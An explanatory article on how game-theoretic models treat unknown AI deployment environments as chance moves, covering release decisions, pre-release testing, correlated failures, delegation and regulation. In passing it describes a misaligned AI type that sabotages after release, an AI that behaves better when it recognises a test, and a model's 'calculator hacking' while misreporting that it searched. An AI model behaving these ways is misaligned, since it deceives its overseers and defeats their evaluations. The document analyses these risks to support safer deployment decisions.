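# Unknown deployment environments as chance moves in game models of AI

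## What a chance move is and what it assumes

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. AI researchers use its models to study when a company should release an AI system, what a regulator should require before release, and how an AI system with its own goals might act under supervision. The answers depend on things that nobody knows at the time of the decision, such as who will use the system, what they will ask of it, who will attack it, and which other systems people will connect to it. These things make up the deployment environment, which is everything outside the AI system that affects how its release turns out.

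Game models often represent an unknown environment by a chance move, a point in the game where the next step is random, with fixed probabilities, and no player with goals chooses it. By convention, an extra player called Nature makes the chance moves, and the environment Nature picks is called the draw. A modeller might give a benign environment a probability of 0.9 and a hostile one 0.1, then work out what a developer who knows these probabilities but not the draw should do. This simple method is exactly right for dice and cards, but for users and attackers it relies on assumptions that are easy to overlook in a diagram of the game.

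### Game trees

A game has players, moves that each player can make, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, taking into account money, reputation and dread. Holzman (2012), in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, represents a game as a tree that branches from a single point. Each branching point is a position where someone has to move, each branch is a possible move, and each path ends with one payoff for each player.

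Players often move without knowing everything that has happened so far. A poker player, for example, cannot see the other hands. The modeller shows this with an information set, a group of positions that the player about to move cannot tell apart. The University of Edinburgh teaches that a player must make the same move at every position in an information set, so a poker player cannot fold only when another player's hand is strong.

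A strategy is a complete plan that names a move for every information set the player might reach. Once every player has a strategy and the tree gives the probabilities for every chance move, each end point has a definite probability. A player's expected payoff is the sum of their payoffs at the end points, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that end point. Game theorists assume that players try to make this sum as large as they can. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. For example, two drivers are in equilibrium if they both keep left or both keep right.

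### What makes Nature different

Holzman defines chance moves as moves "not controlled by any player", which are drawn from a set of possibilities according to a probability distribution. Formally, some branching points of the game tree belong to chance, and each has its own probability distribution over the branches that leave it.

*Games with Missing Information* (Strass, 2023) gives Nature a set of moves, just like the ordinary players, but it defines utility functions, which turn outcomes into payoffs, only for the ordinary players. Nature is therefore non-strategic. Checking whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium means asking whether any player would gain by doing something else, and that question doesn't apply to Nature because it has no payoffs. Its odds stay where the modeller put them, whatever the other players plan. Suppose a developer blocks the most common way of attacking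 its system. Real attackers might look for another way in or go elsewhere, but the probability on the hostile branch stays at 0.1 until the modeller changes it.

Holzman's definition also requires draws at different chance points to be independent. If a developer plans to release two products into the same unknown environment, the modeller therefore has to draw the environment once, before both releases. Two separate draws at the odds above would put one product in a benign environment and the other in a hostile one in 18% of cases, which makes no sense if both go to the same users.

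### The release example

A developer has trained an AI system and can release it or withhold it. Nature has already drawn the environment, and the developer has not seen the draw. The developer's payoff from releasing is +10 in a benign environment and -60 in a hostile one, while the payoff from withholding is 0 in both.

| | Benign (0.9) | Hostile (0.1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | -60 | 3 |
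| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nature moves at the root of the tree, which has two branches. Each branch leads to a point where the developer moves, and both points are in the same information set, so the developer has only two strategies. The expected payoff from releasing is 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 60 = 9 - 6 = 3. This is more than the 0 from not releasing, so a developer who maximizes expected payoff releases, despite a one-in-ten chance of a loss six times the size of the usual gain.

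If the hostile environment has probability p instead of 0.1, releasing is worth 10(1 - p) - 60p, or 10 - 70p. This falls to zero at p = 1/7, about 14.3%, and above that the developer should withhold. More generally, with a gain of G in the good case and a loss of L in the bad one, releasing is worthwhile as long as p is below G/(G + L). A developer who counts the damage to outsiders and puts the loss at 200 would need p below 1/21, and at p = 0.1 it would expect to lose 11 by releasing.

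With one player and one chance move, there is no strategic interaction yet, so an equilibrium is just the developer's best choice. The example is useful because its parts are easy to change one at a time.

### From weather to unknown rules

Game theory has distinguished chance from strategy since the field began. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern began with Robinson Crusoe, who has goods and wants but no neighbours. They conceded in a footnote that he does not control everything, since a farmer depends on the weather. But they regarded such factors as "purely statistical phenomena", so Crusoe can work out the probabilities, take the average result and still solve an ordinary maximisation problem.

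Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted that someone who trades with other people cannot describe their choices by statistical assumptions, because those people are also trying to do well for themselves and what they do depends on what they expect him to do. They built their theory for this case. By their standard, a deployment environment contains both kinds of uncertainty. Power failures and faulty sensors can be described statistically, like the weather, but the choices of attackers, rival firms and many users cannot. A model that puts the whole environment into one chance move applies the statistical description to all of them.

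According to a chronology from UCLA (2017), the tree form in current use comes from two papers that H. W. Kuhn published in 1950 and 1953. It let modellers specify the order of moves and what each player knows at each stage. These trees could still represent only players' ignorance of what had happened in the play, not ignorance of the game itself. Holzman calls information perfect when players know everything that has happened in the current play, including chance moves. He calls it complete when they know the game itself, including its payoffs and probabilities, and know that the others know it too, and so on without end. Bridge has complete but imperfect information, because a player knows the rules, the pack and the scoring but not the other hands.

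In most real conflicts, the players lack complete information. A firm in a price war does not know its rival's costs, so it does not know what the rival gains from any given price. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, explained why theorists had made so little progress on such cases. My choice depends on what I believe about your payoffs, what I think you believe about mine, and what I think you think I believe about yours. If each of these beliefs is a probability distribution, the analysis needs distributions over distributions over distributions, without end.

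### Harsanyi's step

Harsanyi cut the sequence off by replacing a player who does not know the game with one who knows the game but did not see its first move. The Ohio State University lecture notes *Bayesian Games* give the smallest case, in which you are unsure whether a rival has low or high costs. In the rewritten game, Nature first chooses L or H, the rival's costs are low after L and high after H, and you do not see the choice. Your ignorance of the rules is now ignorance of an earlier move, which an information set can represent.

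His own example has two competing firms and four chance moves. Two of the moves determine each firm's costs and finances, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its competitor. Both firms know the joint probabilities of all four moves, but each sees only the two results that concern it. A firm can therefore be uncertain both about its competitor's costs and about how much its competitor knows about it, and the second kind of uncertainty was the source of the endless chain of beliefs.

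The construction requires everything the players don't know to be expressed as unknown payoffs, and Harsanyi argued that this is always possible. Players may not know what their actions will lead to, how much someone values the results, or which actions are open to whom. The first two are already uncertainty about payoffs. Harsanyi converted the third by treating a move that a player cannot make as equivalent to one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. A developer who does not know whether attackers have a certain tool can therefore model them as always having it, and let Nature decide whether using it would give them such a low payoff.

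A player's type is whatever that player privately knows at the start. Nature draws everyone's types from one joint distribution. Each player learns only their own type, then uses it and the joint distribution to calculate the probabilities of the others' types. Harsanyi named this distribution the basic probability distribution. Later writers call it a common prior, meaning the probabilities that all players assign to the possible draws before seeing any evidence.

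Players who share a prior can still hold quite different beliefs, but only because they have seen different things. Suppose two firms both have low costs with probability 0.4, both have high costs with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. A firm that learns its own costs are low assigns probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to its rival having low costs too. A firm that learns its own costs are high assigns only 0.2 to its rival having low costs.

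The rewritten game can stand in for the original only if the players' actual beliefs equal those the common prior would give them. Harsanyi called two games that meet this condition Bayes-equivalent and postulated that a player should choose the same way in both. Sometimes no single prior can produce the players' beliefs, and Harsanyi called such games inconsistent in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968). A developer and a regulator who disagree before either has seen any evidence may well be in an inconsistent game.

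He wrote that one can imagine the players coming at random from "hypothetical populations" of individuals with different characteristics, but he did not suppose that this lottery had actually taken place. For a trained AI system, such a population consists of all the systems that the same training process might have produced from other random starting values. It is much less clear what the population would be for the environment that a particular product will meet next spring.

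### What the draw can stand for

In models of AI the same symbol, a point with probabilities on its branches, does several different jobs.

The chance move can stand for the users and their tasks, as in the release example. The draw then determines facts about the world outside the AI system, and the system is the same in every branch. "Hostile" is shorthand for a mix of people and requests for which releasing the system turns out badly.

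A draw can also determine the size of the harm while the users stay the same. Suppose the loss in the hostile environment is either 20 or 100, with even odds, instead of a certain 60. The average loss is still 60 and releasing is still worth 3, so nothing changes for a developer who knows neither the environment nor the size of the loss. Now suppose the developer learns the size before deciding. If the loss would be 20, releasing is worth 9 - 2 = 7. If it would be 100, releasing is worth 9 - 10 = -1, so the developer withholds and gets 0. The average over the two cases is 3.5, half a point more than without the knowledge.

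When Nature draws the AI's own type instead, the AI is a player and the draw determines its preferences. Suppose the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developer intended, with probability 0.9, and misaligned with probability 0.1. The developer decides whether to release it without knowing its type. After a release, the system either cooperates, which gives the developer a payoff of +10, or sabotages, which gives the developer −60. Suppose also that the aligned type gets a higher payoff from cooperating and the misaligned type gets a higher payoff from sabotage. In equilibrium, the aligned type cooperates and the misaligned type sabotages, so the developer's expected payoff from releasing is 3, as before.

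The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier version, but chance now picks a motive rather than the harm itself, and the harm follows from a choice that the developer can influence. If the developer adds monitoring that makes sabotage a net loss for the system, the misaligned type also does better by cooperating, and releasing is worth 10 minus the cost of the monitoring. Nature's probabilities are unchanged. A modeller who had written "hostile, 0.1" at the root could represent this improvement only by changing the numbers by hand.

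The chance move can also determine whether the AI is in a test or in real use. The developer normally knows which, having set up the test, but the AI has to act without knowing. If both situations are in the same information set for the AI, it must behave the same way in both, so good behaviour in the test carries over to real use. The probability of a test depends on how much testing the developer does, so one of the players sets this "chance" probability.

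### Who sees the draw

The modeller decides who observes the result of a chance move by drawing the information sets, since the move's definition does not specify this. Two games with the same odds and payoffs can therefore be very different if their information sets differ.

If the developer in the release example sees the environment before deciding, the two decision points become separate information sets, and there are four strategies instead of two. Always releasing is still worth 3, and never releasing is still worth 0. Releasing only in the benign environment is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and releasing only in the hostile one is worth -6. The probabilities and payoffs are the same as before, but the best expected payoff rises from 3 to 9 because the developer now avoids the expected loss of 6 from releasing in the hostile environment.

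At the other extreme, a draw that no player ever sees does not need to be in the tree. Harsanyi removed such unknowns at an early stage of his analysis by averaging the payoffs over them. Averaging reduces the basic release example to a choice between a certain 3 and a certain 0. Nature's move needs to be in the tree only if some player learns something about the draw before choosing. Saying that a model "includes uncertainty about deployment" is therefore not very informative without specifying who is uncertain and whether any other player has already seen the draw.

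### What the device assumes

The players have to know the odds. Holzman includes the probability distributions in what everybody knows in a game of complete information, and in Harsanyi's rewritten games all players know the common prior. The odds for dice come from their shape and from long experience. A new kind of AI system has no such record, so the 0.1 is somebody's estimate. Under what Harsanyi called the Bayesian hypothesis, players treat their own estimates exactly as they would treat measured frequencies of the same size. But if the true figure in the release example is 0.15, releasing is worth -0.5, and the developer who trusted the 0.1 has made the wrong choice. Uncertainty about the odds themselves is called ambiguity, as opposed to risk, where the odds are known. Some models handle ambiguity with a worst-case Nature, a calculating device in which the draw is always the one that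 hurts the decision maker most.

The list of environments also has to be complete. The branches at a chance point cover all the possibilities, and their probabilities add up to one. An environment the modeller did not think of has no branch and so no probability. Later evidence cannot give it any, because evidence only moves probability among existing branches. The developer in the release example may learn that the environment is more or less likely to be hostile than expected, but cannot learn that it is of a third kind.

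Finally, the draw has to be independent of what the players do. Harsanyi had players assign probabilities at least to the unknown "variables not depending on the players' own strategy choices", which fits a rival's costs or the hands in a card game well enough. A game tree allows some dependence, because each chance point has its own distribution. If the chance point comes after the developer's move, the odds can differ between a limited release and an open one. But the modeller has to set these odds in advance, and nothing in the game explains them. If the modeller replaces Nature with an attacker who sees the release and gains from making the environment hostile, there are no odds to set. The attacker strikes after every release, so releasing is worth -60 instead of 3, and the developer withholds.

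## How a developer's uncertainty is modelled

In the release example, the developer either knew nothing about the environment and could expect a payoff of 3, or knew it exactly and could expect 9. Real developers are usually between these two cases. They test a system before releasing it and learn something about the environment from the results, which can be wrong in either direction.

### Tests as noisy signals

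A modeller adds a test to the tree as a second chance move. Nature draws the environment, then draws a test result with probabilities that depend on the environment. Suppose the test flags 80% of hostile environments and 10% of benign ones. The developer sees the result but not the environment, so its four decision points fall into two information sets, one for a flag and one for no flag.

| | Benign | Hostile | Total | Chance of hostile, given the result |
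|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 47% |
| No flag | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 2.4% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule by dividing the hostile figure in each row by the row's total. The threshold for withholding is still 14.3%. A flag raises the chance of a hostile environment from 10% to 47%, so the developer withholds. No flag lowers it to 2.4%, so the developer releases. This policy has an expected value of 0.81 × 10 - 0.02 × 60 = 8.1 - 1.2 = 6.9. Even after a flag, the environment is slightly more likely to be benign than hostile, and the developer withholds only because the possible loss is six times the possible gain.

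### The value of information

The value of information is the best expected payoff with the information minus the best expected payoff without it. For this test it is 6.9 - 3 = 3.9, which is the most payoff the developer should give up to run the test. Perfect knowledge of the environment would be worth 9 - 3 = 6.

A test's value comes entirely from decisions that its result changes. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, consider a firm that evaluates an AI system already in use. They define the evaluation's value as the fall in the firm's expected loss when it chooses its repairs after the evaluation instead of before. They prove that even a thorough evaluation has no value if the firm cannot make repairs or has fixed the repair schedule in advance. Similarly, a developer who has promised investors a launch date and will release whatever the result gets 3 without the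 test and 3 minus the cost of testing with it.

A test can be informative without improving the developer's payoff. If it flags a share h of hostile environments and a smaller share f of benign ones, acting on it adds 6h - 9f to the payoff. This is because one environment in ten is hostile and catching it saves 60, while a false alarm in any of the other nine loses 10. The test therefore helps only if it flags hostile environments at more than 1.5 times the rate of benign ones. A test with rates of 14% and 10% doesn't help, because a flag raises the chance of a hostile environment to only 13.5%, and the developer releases anyway. A test that flags every hostile environment and half of the benign ones adds 1.5, less than the original test, which misses one hostile environment in five.

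Further tests add less and less value. Suppose the developer runs a second test with the same error rates as the first, and the two tests' errors are independent. The best policy is then to release only if neither test raises a flag. This policy is worth 7.05, so the second test adds 0.15. If the second test's errors are the same as the first's, it adds nothing.

In practice, the error rates treated as known above are also estimates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the forecasts from one kind of test with what happened after release. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release they made the same count on real traffic. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the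 real rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although they were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

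Errors of this size matter a lot in the release example. If the test catches 20% of hostile environments instead of the assumed 80%, its value is 0.3 instead of 3.9, and a developer who sees no flag believes the risk is 2.4% when it is 9%. An AI system that recognises tests and behaves better in them would lower the detection rate in this way.

Test results also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI system that interviews job applicants, using 2,611 interviews that human reviewers scored between March and August 2026. In their model, the system's reliability shifts by a random amount every week, so there is a new chance move each week instead of only one at the start. They estimate that after about five weeks the uncertainty is as large as the biggest change they saw from any software update. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a handful of sudden jumps.

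### One shared draw or many separate ones

A developer releases a system once, but people use it many times. The modeller has to decide whether Nature draws the deployment environment once for all of these uses or separately for each one.

Suppose there are 10,000 uses, each with a 0.1% chance of harm. If each use has a separate draw, the number of harms falls between 4 and 17 more than 97% of the time, and the chance of no harm is about 1 in 22,000. If all the uses share one draw, there is a 99.9% chance of no harm and a 0.1% chance of 10,000 harms. The expected number of harms is 10 in both cases.

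If every harm costs the same and nobody can change course along the way, the developer can ignore the difference, because its expected payoff depends only on the average number of harms. But losses often grow faster than the number of harms. Suppose each harm costs 1, and more than 1,000 harms bankrupt the developer, which costs another 50,000. The expected loss is still 10 with separate draws, but with a shared draw it is 10 + 0.001 × 50,000 = 60. Insurers have the same problem. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, as saying that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss at one client but cannot easily price a failure at an AI provider that hits many clients at once.

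The difference also matters if the developer can stop. With a shared draw, the developer learns from the first use what all the others will be like. If harm shows before the other uses go ahead, a developer who starts with one user and withdraws the system if it causes harm will never see more than one harm, and the expected number falls from 10 to 0.001. With separate draws and a known rate, a harm in the first use is no reason to stop, because the second use is just as risky as the first. A staged release is therefore most useful when the draw is shared.

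Copies of an AI system share their flaws, which is a good reason to expect shared draws. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that many AI agents, meaning systems that take actions by themselves, will probably run on a small number of similar models and so fail in similar ways. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, measure risk in a large group of agents by the average loss in the worst cases. They show that when the agents share a model, this risk cannot fall below some minimum, however many agents there are. Their numbers are illustrative, so they don't establish how high that minimum is.

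Buying from several suppliers may not turn a shared draw into separate ones. In experiments with language models in financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. It is not known whether this holds outside finance. Some shared draws have nothing to do with the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of a single court ruling that expands the liability of many otherwise unrelated businesses at once.

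Most deployments probably involve both kinds of draw, and a tree can include both. In one such tree, Nature first draws the environment, which is benign with probability 0.9 and hostile with probability 0.1. Nature then draws separately for each use, with no chance of harm in the benign environment and a 1% chance in the hostile one. The average is again 10 harms in 10,000 uses, but the developer sees either none or about 100. The developer also learns gradually which environment it faces. After 100 uses without harm, its estimate of the chance that the environment is hostile falls from 10% to about 4%, and a single harm would raise it to 100%.

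Statistical guarantees for testing depend on how the modeller assumes sessions are drawn. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) ask how long a developer should keep testing before the next session is unlikely to show a new kind of failure. They assume that each session is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. The chance of a new kind of failure can then only fall as the developer's list of known failures grows, so an upper limit on that chance at one point in testing also holds later. In their trials on recorded coding sessions, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring that limit below 10% when every label was correct.

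Li and colleagues point out that the task would be hopeless if the rate could change arbitrarily from one session to the next, because past sessions would provide no information about future ones. Their method allows the test tasks to differ from the real ones only if the tester knows how much more or less common each task is in real use. Ten thousand separate sessions with this spring's users all come from this spring's environment, so they provide a sample of only one environment.

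### Unknown user intent in *Safety Game*

A company that rents a language model usually can't retrain it but can choose which of the model's possible replies to send. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) treats this choice as a game against a user whose intentions are unknown. In its example, a user asks how to create a strong chemical reaction at home. One possible reply describes a mixture that gives off toxic gas, another refuses to help, and a third suggests baking soda and vinegar.

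The method scores each reply by asking the same language model whether it answers the question well and whether it might be harmful. The two scores are the logarithms of the probabilities of "yes" to each question. Subtracting the scores of a standard refusal gives the reply's gain in helpfulness, M, and its extra risk, Δ, both zero for the refusal.

At the root of the game, a chance event picks one of two modes. With probability 1/(β+1) the user is benign and only helpfulness counts. With probability β/(β+1) the user's intent is hostile or ambiguous, and the system pays a penalty if its extra risk exceeds a budget T. The number β sets how cautious the system is. At β = 10, the value in most of the experiments, the two probabilities are 1/11 and 10/11. The system does not see the draw, so it has to choose one set of probabilities π for sending the various replies and use it in both modes.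 It solves

max over π, min over λ: 1/(β+1) × Σ πᵢMᵢ - β/(β+1) × λ × (Σ πᵢΔᵢ - T)

where λ is between 0 and 1. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh describe λ as the system's own control over how often the penalty applies. But the formula picks the λ that is worst for the system, so λ works more like an opponent, who applies the full penalty when the average risk is over budget and none when it is under. The chance move therefore covers only the user's intent, and a worst-case calculation handles the penalty.

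If β is large enough, exceeding the risk budget T is never optimal. The problem then simplifies to maximising the average gain in helpfulness while keeping the average extra risk at or below T, which the method does for each request.

Suppose a bold reply has a gain of 4 and an extra risk of 3, a careful reply has a gain of 2 and an extra risk of 0.5, and the budget for extra risk is 1. The best choice is to send the bold reply 20% of the time and the careful one 80% of the time, for an average gain of 2.4 and an average extra risk of 1. A filter that blocked every reply with an extra risk above 1 would always send the careful reply, for a gain of 2. The mixture does better because the budget limits only the average. However, one user in five gets a reply with three times the budgeted risk.

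Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared their method with six other ways of ranking replies, using five language models and four sets of questions. It did best or tied for best in 14 of the 20 combinations. The most informative comparison used 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 ready-made replies that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. With risk scores from a separate safety classifier, *Safety Game* picked a safe reply 419 times, while the best simple threshold on the same scores did so 338 times. This suggests that the gain comes at least partly from the selection rule. The method did badly with the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, which complied with 41.5% of the unsafe requests, compared with 22% under the best alternative. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute this to the model's poor assessment of its own replies, and report that the method recovered with the external classifier.

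These results are little evidence of whether the chance move describes users well. Nobody measured how many users have bad intentions. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh chose β by hand, and the odds are the same for a question about bleach as for one about baking soda. They present β as a setting for caution, not an estimate, which partly answers this objection but means that 10/11 is not really a probability.

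Their stronger answer is that the odds hardly matter. In the example above, every β over 0.8 gives the same mixture, so the probability of the hostile mode could be anything from 45% to nearly 100% without changing it. In their tests on one set of questions, accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points when β went from 1 to 100. The result depends instead on the budget T, which they tuned on a small sample of questions for each task. They acknowledge that choosing T without such tuning is an open problem. A sample also can't show how users will reword their requests once they learn what gets through.

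### Delegating tasks that nobody has seen yet

A chance move can also represent the tasks an AI system will face. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a person should let an AI system make decisions for them. The system may have more information than the person but somewhat different goals, and the person is unsure about both.

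They begin with a very demanding standard, under which the person is willing to delegate any decision to the system. They prove that, under some technical conditions, this is rational only if the person would agree with the system's preferences after learning what it believes and wants. Whenever the person would then strictly prefer one action to another, the system must prefer it too. The proof shows that if the two would rank any pair of actions differently, some possible task offers only those two actions, and the person loses by delegating it.

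Their example of a more limited handover is a bet on rain that pays 1 - x if it rains and costs x if it doesn't. The person thinks rain is 50% likely. The system will give a probability of either 60% or 40%, but the person believes it is so underconfident that rain is certain if it gives 60% and impossible if it gives 40%. At x = 0.5, the person therefore expects the system to take the bet exactly when it is going to rain, which makes delegating worth 0.25, while deciding alone has an expected payoff of 0. At prices below 0.4 or above 0.6, the system makes the same choice as the person would. Delegating this bet is therefore no worse than deciding alone at any price.

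In a variant of the bet, the price is 0.9 and the bet is cancelled if the system says 40%. The person should accept, because the bet only goes ahead when rain is certain, which makes it worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The system turns it down because it assigns rain a 60% chance, which is too low for that price. A person who delegates all bets would miss this gain, even though delegating the ordinary rain bet was sensible.

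Most real cases fall between delegating one known bet and delegating every possible decision. Herrmann and colleagues represent them with a probability distribution over tasks, and the person should delegate if the system would do better on average. Suppose the system scores 5 points more than the person on routine tasks and 45 points less on unusual ones. Delegating is better as long as fewer than 10% of the tasks are unusual. Even with the same system and the same goals, a clerk's office might easily meet that condition while a hospital might not.

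A more capable system may meet different tasks from those the person delegating to it would have met. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same goals and beliefs, and both open any box whose contents are worth zero or more on average. Alice can reach three boxes, and Bob can reach the same three plus two good ones. If each is equally likely to meet any box within reach, Alice gets 0.67 on average and Bob gets 1.9, so Alice should delegate to Bob.

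### Where the distribution of tasks comes from

The result for Alice and Bob depends on all five boxes being equally likely. Neither of them would open the worst box. If Bob met it 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time, he would average only 0.24, and Alice should keep the job. For a real system, somebody has to supply these probabilities before the tasks arrive.

Herrmann and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to learn by trying. The person delegates some tasks, keeps others and gradually shifts towards whichever works better. In their simulations, the person usually settles on the right choice if the payoffs don't vary too much. They concede that this method becomes less useful as the stakes rise, since a person cannot learn from repeated disasters. The method also assumes that every round is a separate draw from the same distribution, so it would not protect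 anyone against a shared draw that turns out badly after the trial period.

Records of past use are another source. Williams and colleagues sampled their conversations from recent traffic. They found that most of their largest forecasting errors came from flaws in the simulation rather than changes in what users were asking. Without those flaws, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so old conversations were a fairly good guide to new ones, at least for successive versions of one chat product. People outside OpenAI can do something similar with public data, but less accurately. With public chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent records.

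Williams and colleagues warn against relying on conversations with an old model when the new model can do things the old one couldn't, because those conversations contain no requests for them. Even if users stay the same, a sample can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million, but a product with 100 million conversations a week would produce about ten such failures every week.

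## How a regulator's uncertainty is modelled

When a regulator can forbid a release, the regulator and the developer both have to judge the same chance move. They may disagree about the odds, stand to lose different amounts in a hostile environment, or have seen different evidence. Any of these differences can lead the regulator to forbid a release the developer wants, but they call for different remedies.

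### Two parties and one draw

Suppose the developer in the release example puts the chance of a hostile environment at 0.1 and the regulator puts it at 0.2. Both use the same payoffs for release, -60 if the environment is hostile and +10 if it is not. The developer values release at 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 60 = 3, while the regulator values it at 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 60 = -4 and forbids it.

A test can settle this dispute even if neither side changes its prior. The earlier test flags 80% of hostile environments and 10% of benign ones. A flag raises the regulator's estimate that the environment is hostile from 20% to 67%, and no flag lowers it to 5.3%. The threshold for withholding is 14.3%, so the regulator, like the developer, wants to release only if the test raises no flag. The regulator values this rule at 7.2 - 2.4 = 4.8, and the developer values it at 6.9. The rule is best for anyone with a prior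 between 2% and 43%.

The developer and the regulator may still disagree about whether to pay for the test. It is worth 3.9 to the developer, who would otherwise release and expect 3. It is worth 4.8 to the regulator, who would otherwise forbid the release and get 0. If the test costs 4.5, the developer would rather release without it, so the regulator has a reason to make it compulsory, even though both would act on its result in the same way.

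Suppose the regulator agrees that the chance is 0.1 but puts the loss at 130, because it counts harm to outsiders. It values release at 9 - 13 = -4, as the pessimistic regulator does. A simple remedy is to make the developer pay for the other 70, so that it also values release at -4 and withholds. Liability does not resolve a disagreement over the odds, because in that case the developer already counts the full loss and still expects to gain.

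The parties can also agree on the prior but see different evidence. Suppose both start at 0.1 and only the developer sees the test result. If their payoffs are the same, the regulator can leave the decision to the developer and expect 6.9. But suppose the loss is 200 and the developer bears only 5 of it. Even after a flag, the developer expects to gain 2.9 from releasing, so it releases regardless of the result. The regulator could expect 4.1 if it saw the result, but without seeing it, the regulator must choose between an expected -11 from allowing the release and 0 from forbidding it. Asking the developer doesn't help, because the developer would always report that there was no flag.

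### When beliefs differ and stay hidden

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a regulator who disagrees with a developer about the odds of harm and cannot observe the developer's beliefs. The developer has already designed an AI system and can sell it to N households over two periods. Each user gets a benefit u. The system may harm its users, which lowers the price they will pay, and it may harm everyone else, for example by making fraud easier. Nobody knows how large the harm to others will be, but the developer never expects it to be larger than the regulator does. Guerreiro and colleagues call these differing beliefs dogmatic, meaning that they do not come from different evidence.

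In the first period, the developer can sell to everyone or run a beta test by releasing to a limited number of users, μ. The test produces a public signal about the harm with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes a signal certain and α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the chance of a signal rises with the size of the test. In the second period, the developer can expand the release or withdraw it, and withdrawal ends the harm.

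Immediate full release is good for society if

u - I ≥ (N + χ)E

where I is the expected harm to a user and E is the expected harm that each user does to each other person, both according to the regulator. The number χ is 1 if the developer also suffers from this harm and 0 if it doesn't. An unregulated developer compares u - I only with χ times its own estimate of E, so it ignores the harm to all N households.

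If full release fails this condition, a test may still be worthwhile, because a loss on a few users can lead to a better decision for everyone. The best number of test users is

μ* = κ × min{(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1-α)), 1}

where Λ is the expected gain per household from deciding after a signal, divided by the expected loss per test user. It also includes a weight for how much the second period matters relative to the first.

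In the release example, suppose the system sells for 10 per user and each user in a hostile environment costs other people 70, so society gets +10 or -60 as before. The developer bears none of the harm. The regulator's prior is 0.2, the two periods matter equally, and the signal has the same error rates as the earlier test. Then Λ = 4.8/4 = 1.2. If α is 0.5 and only a release to everyone makes a signal certain, the best test covers (0.5 × 1.2)² = 36% of the population, so an optimal "limited" test can be quite large. This test has a 60% chance of producing a signal.

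### Why taxes on harm fail

Economists' usual remedy for harm to others is a Pigouvian tax, which charges whoever causes the harm for its full cost. The regulator can collect the tax after the harm happens, much as a court awards damages, or in advance, based on the harm it expects.

If the regulator collects payment afterwards, the developer in the example pays 70 per user in a hostile environment and nothing in a benign one. A developer that shared the regulator's prior would expect to pay 14 per user and would make exactly the choices the regulator wants. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the choices match in their general model. But a developer that puts the probability of a hostile environment at 0.1 expects to pay 7 on a sale worth 10, so it releases to everyone.

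Limited liability weakens this tax further. If the developer cannot pay more than its revenue, it pays 10 per user in a hostile environment instead of 70. Even a developer who agrees with the regulator about the probability of a hostile environment then expects to pay only 2 per user, so it releases.

Collecting in advance prevents the developer from underestimating the bill, because the regulator charges 14 per user based on its own estimate. The developer would then lose 4 on each user in the first period, so it no longer wants an immediate full release. But it wants too large a test, because it expects more from testing than the regulator does: it thinks a signal would be favourable 83% of the time, while the regulator thinks 76%. In the example, it would test on 43% of the population instead of 36%.

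An extra charge could correct this, but the right amount depends on the developer's prior, which the regulator cannot see. If asked, the developer has a reason to overstate its pessimism, because that lowers the charge. Guerreiro and colleagues represent the hidden belief as another chance move, in which nature draws the developer's optimism from a distribution ranging from expecting no harm to agreeing with the regulator. The regulator knows this distribution, but with a single tax rate per user it can only balance the errors of different developers, some of whom still test on too many people and others on too few.

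### The two-stage rule

Guerreiro and colleagues' solution is to limit the number of users directly. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release if the inequality above holds, and otherwise caps the test at μ*. In the second, it updates its estimates using the public results, applies the inequality again, and either allows everyone to use the system or orders its withdrawal. They prove that this rule reaches the social optimum without the regulator learning what the developer believes.

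The proof assumes that every possible developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator and bears only part of the harm. Left alone, such a developer would test on more people than the regulator wants, so it sells up to the cap whatever it believes. The proof would not work for a developer much more pessimistic than the regulator, who might test on fewer people than the cap allows. The "mandatory test" only sets an upper limit, so it cannot make anyone test more.

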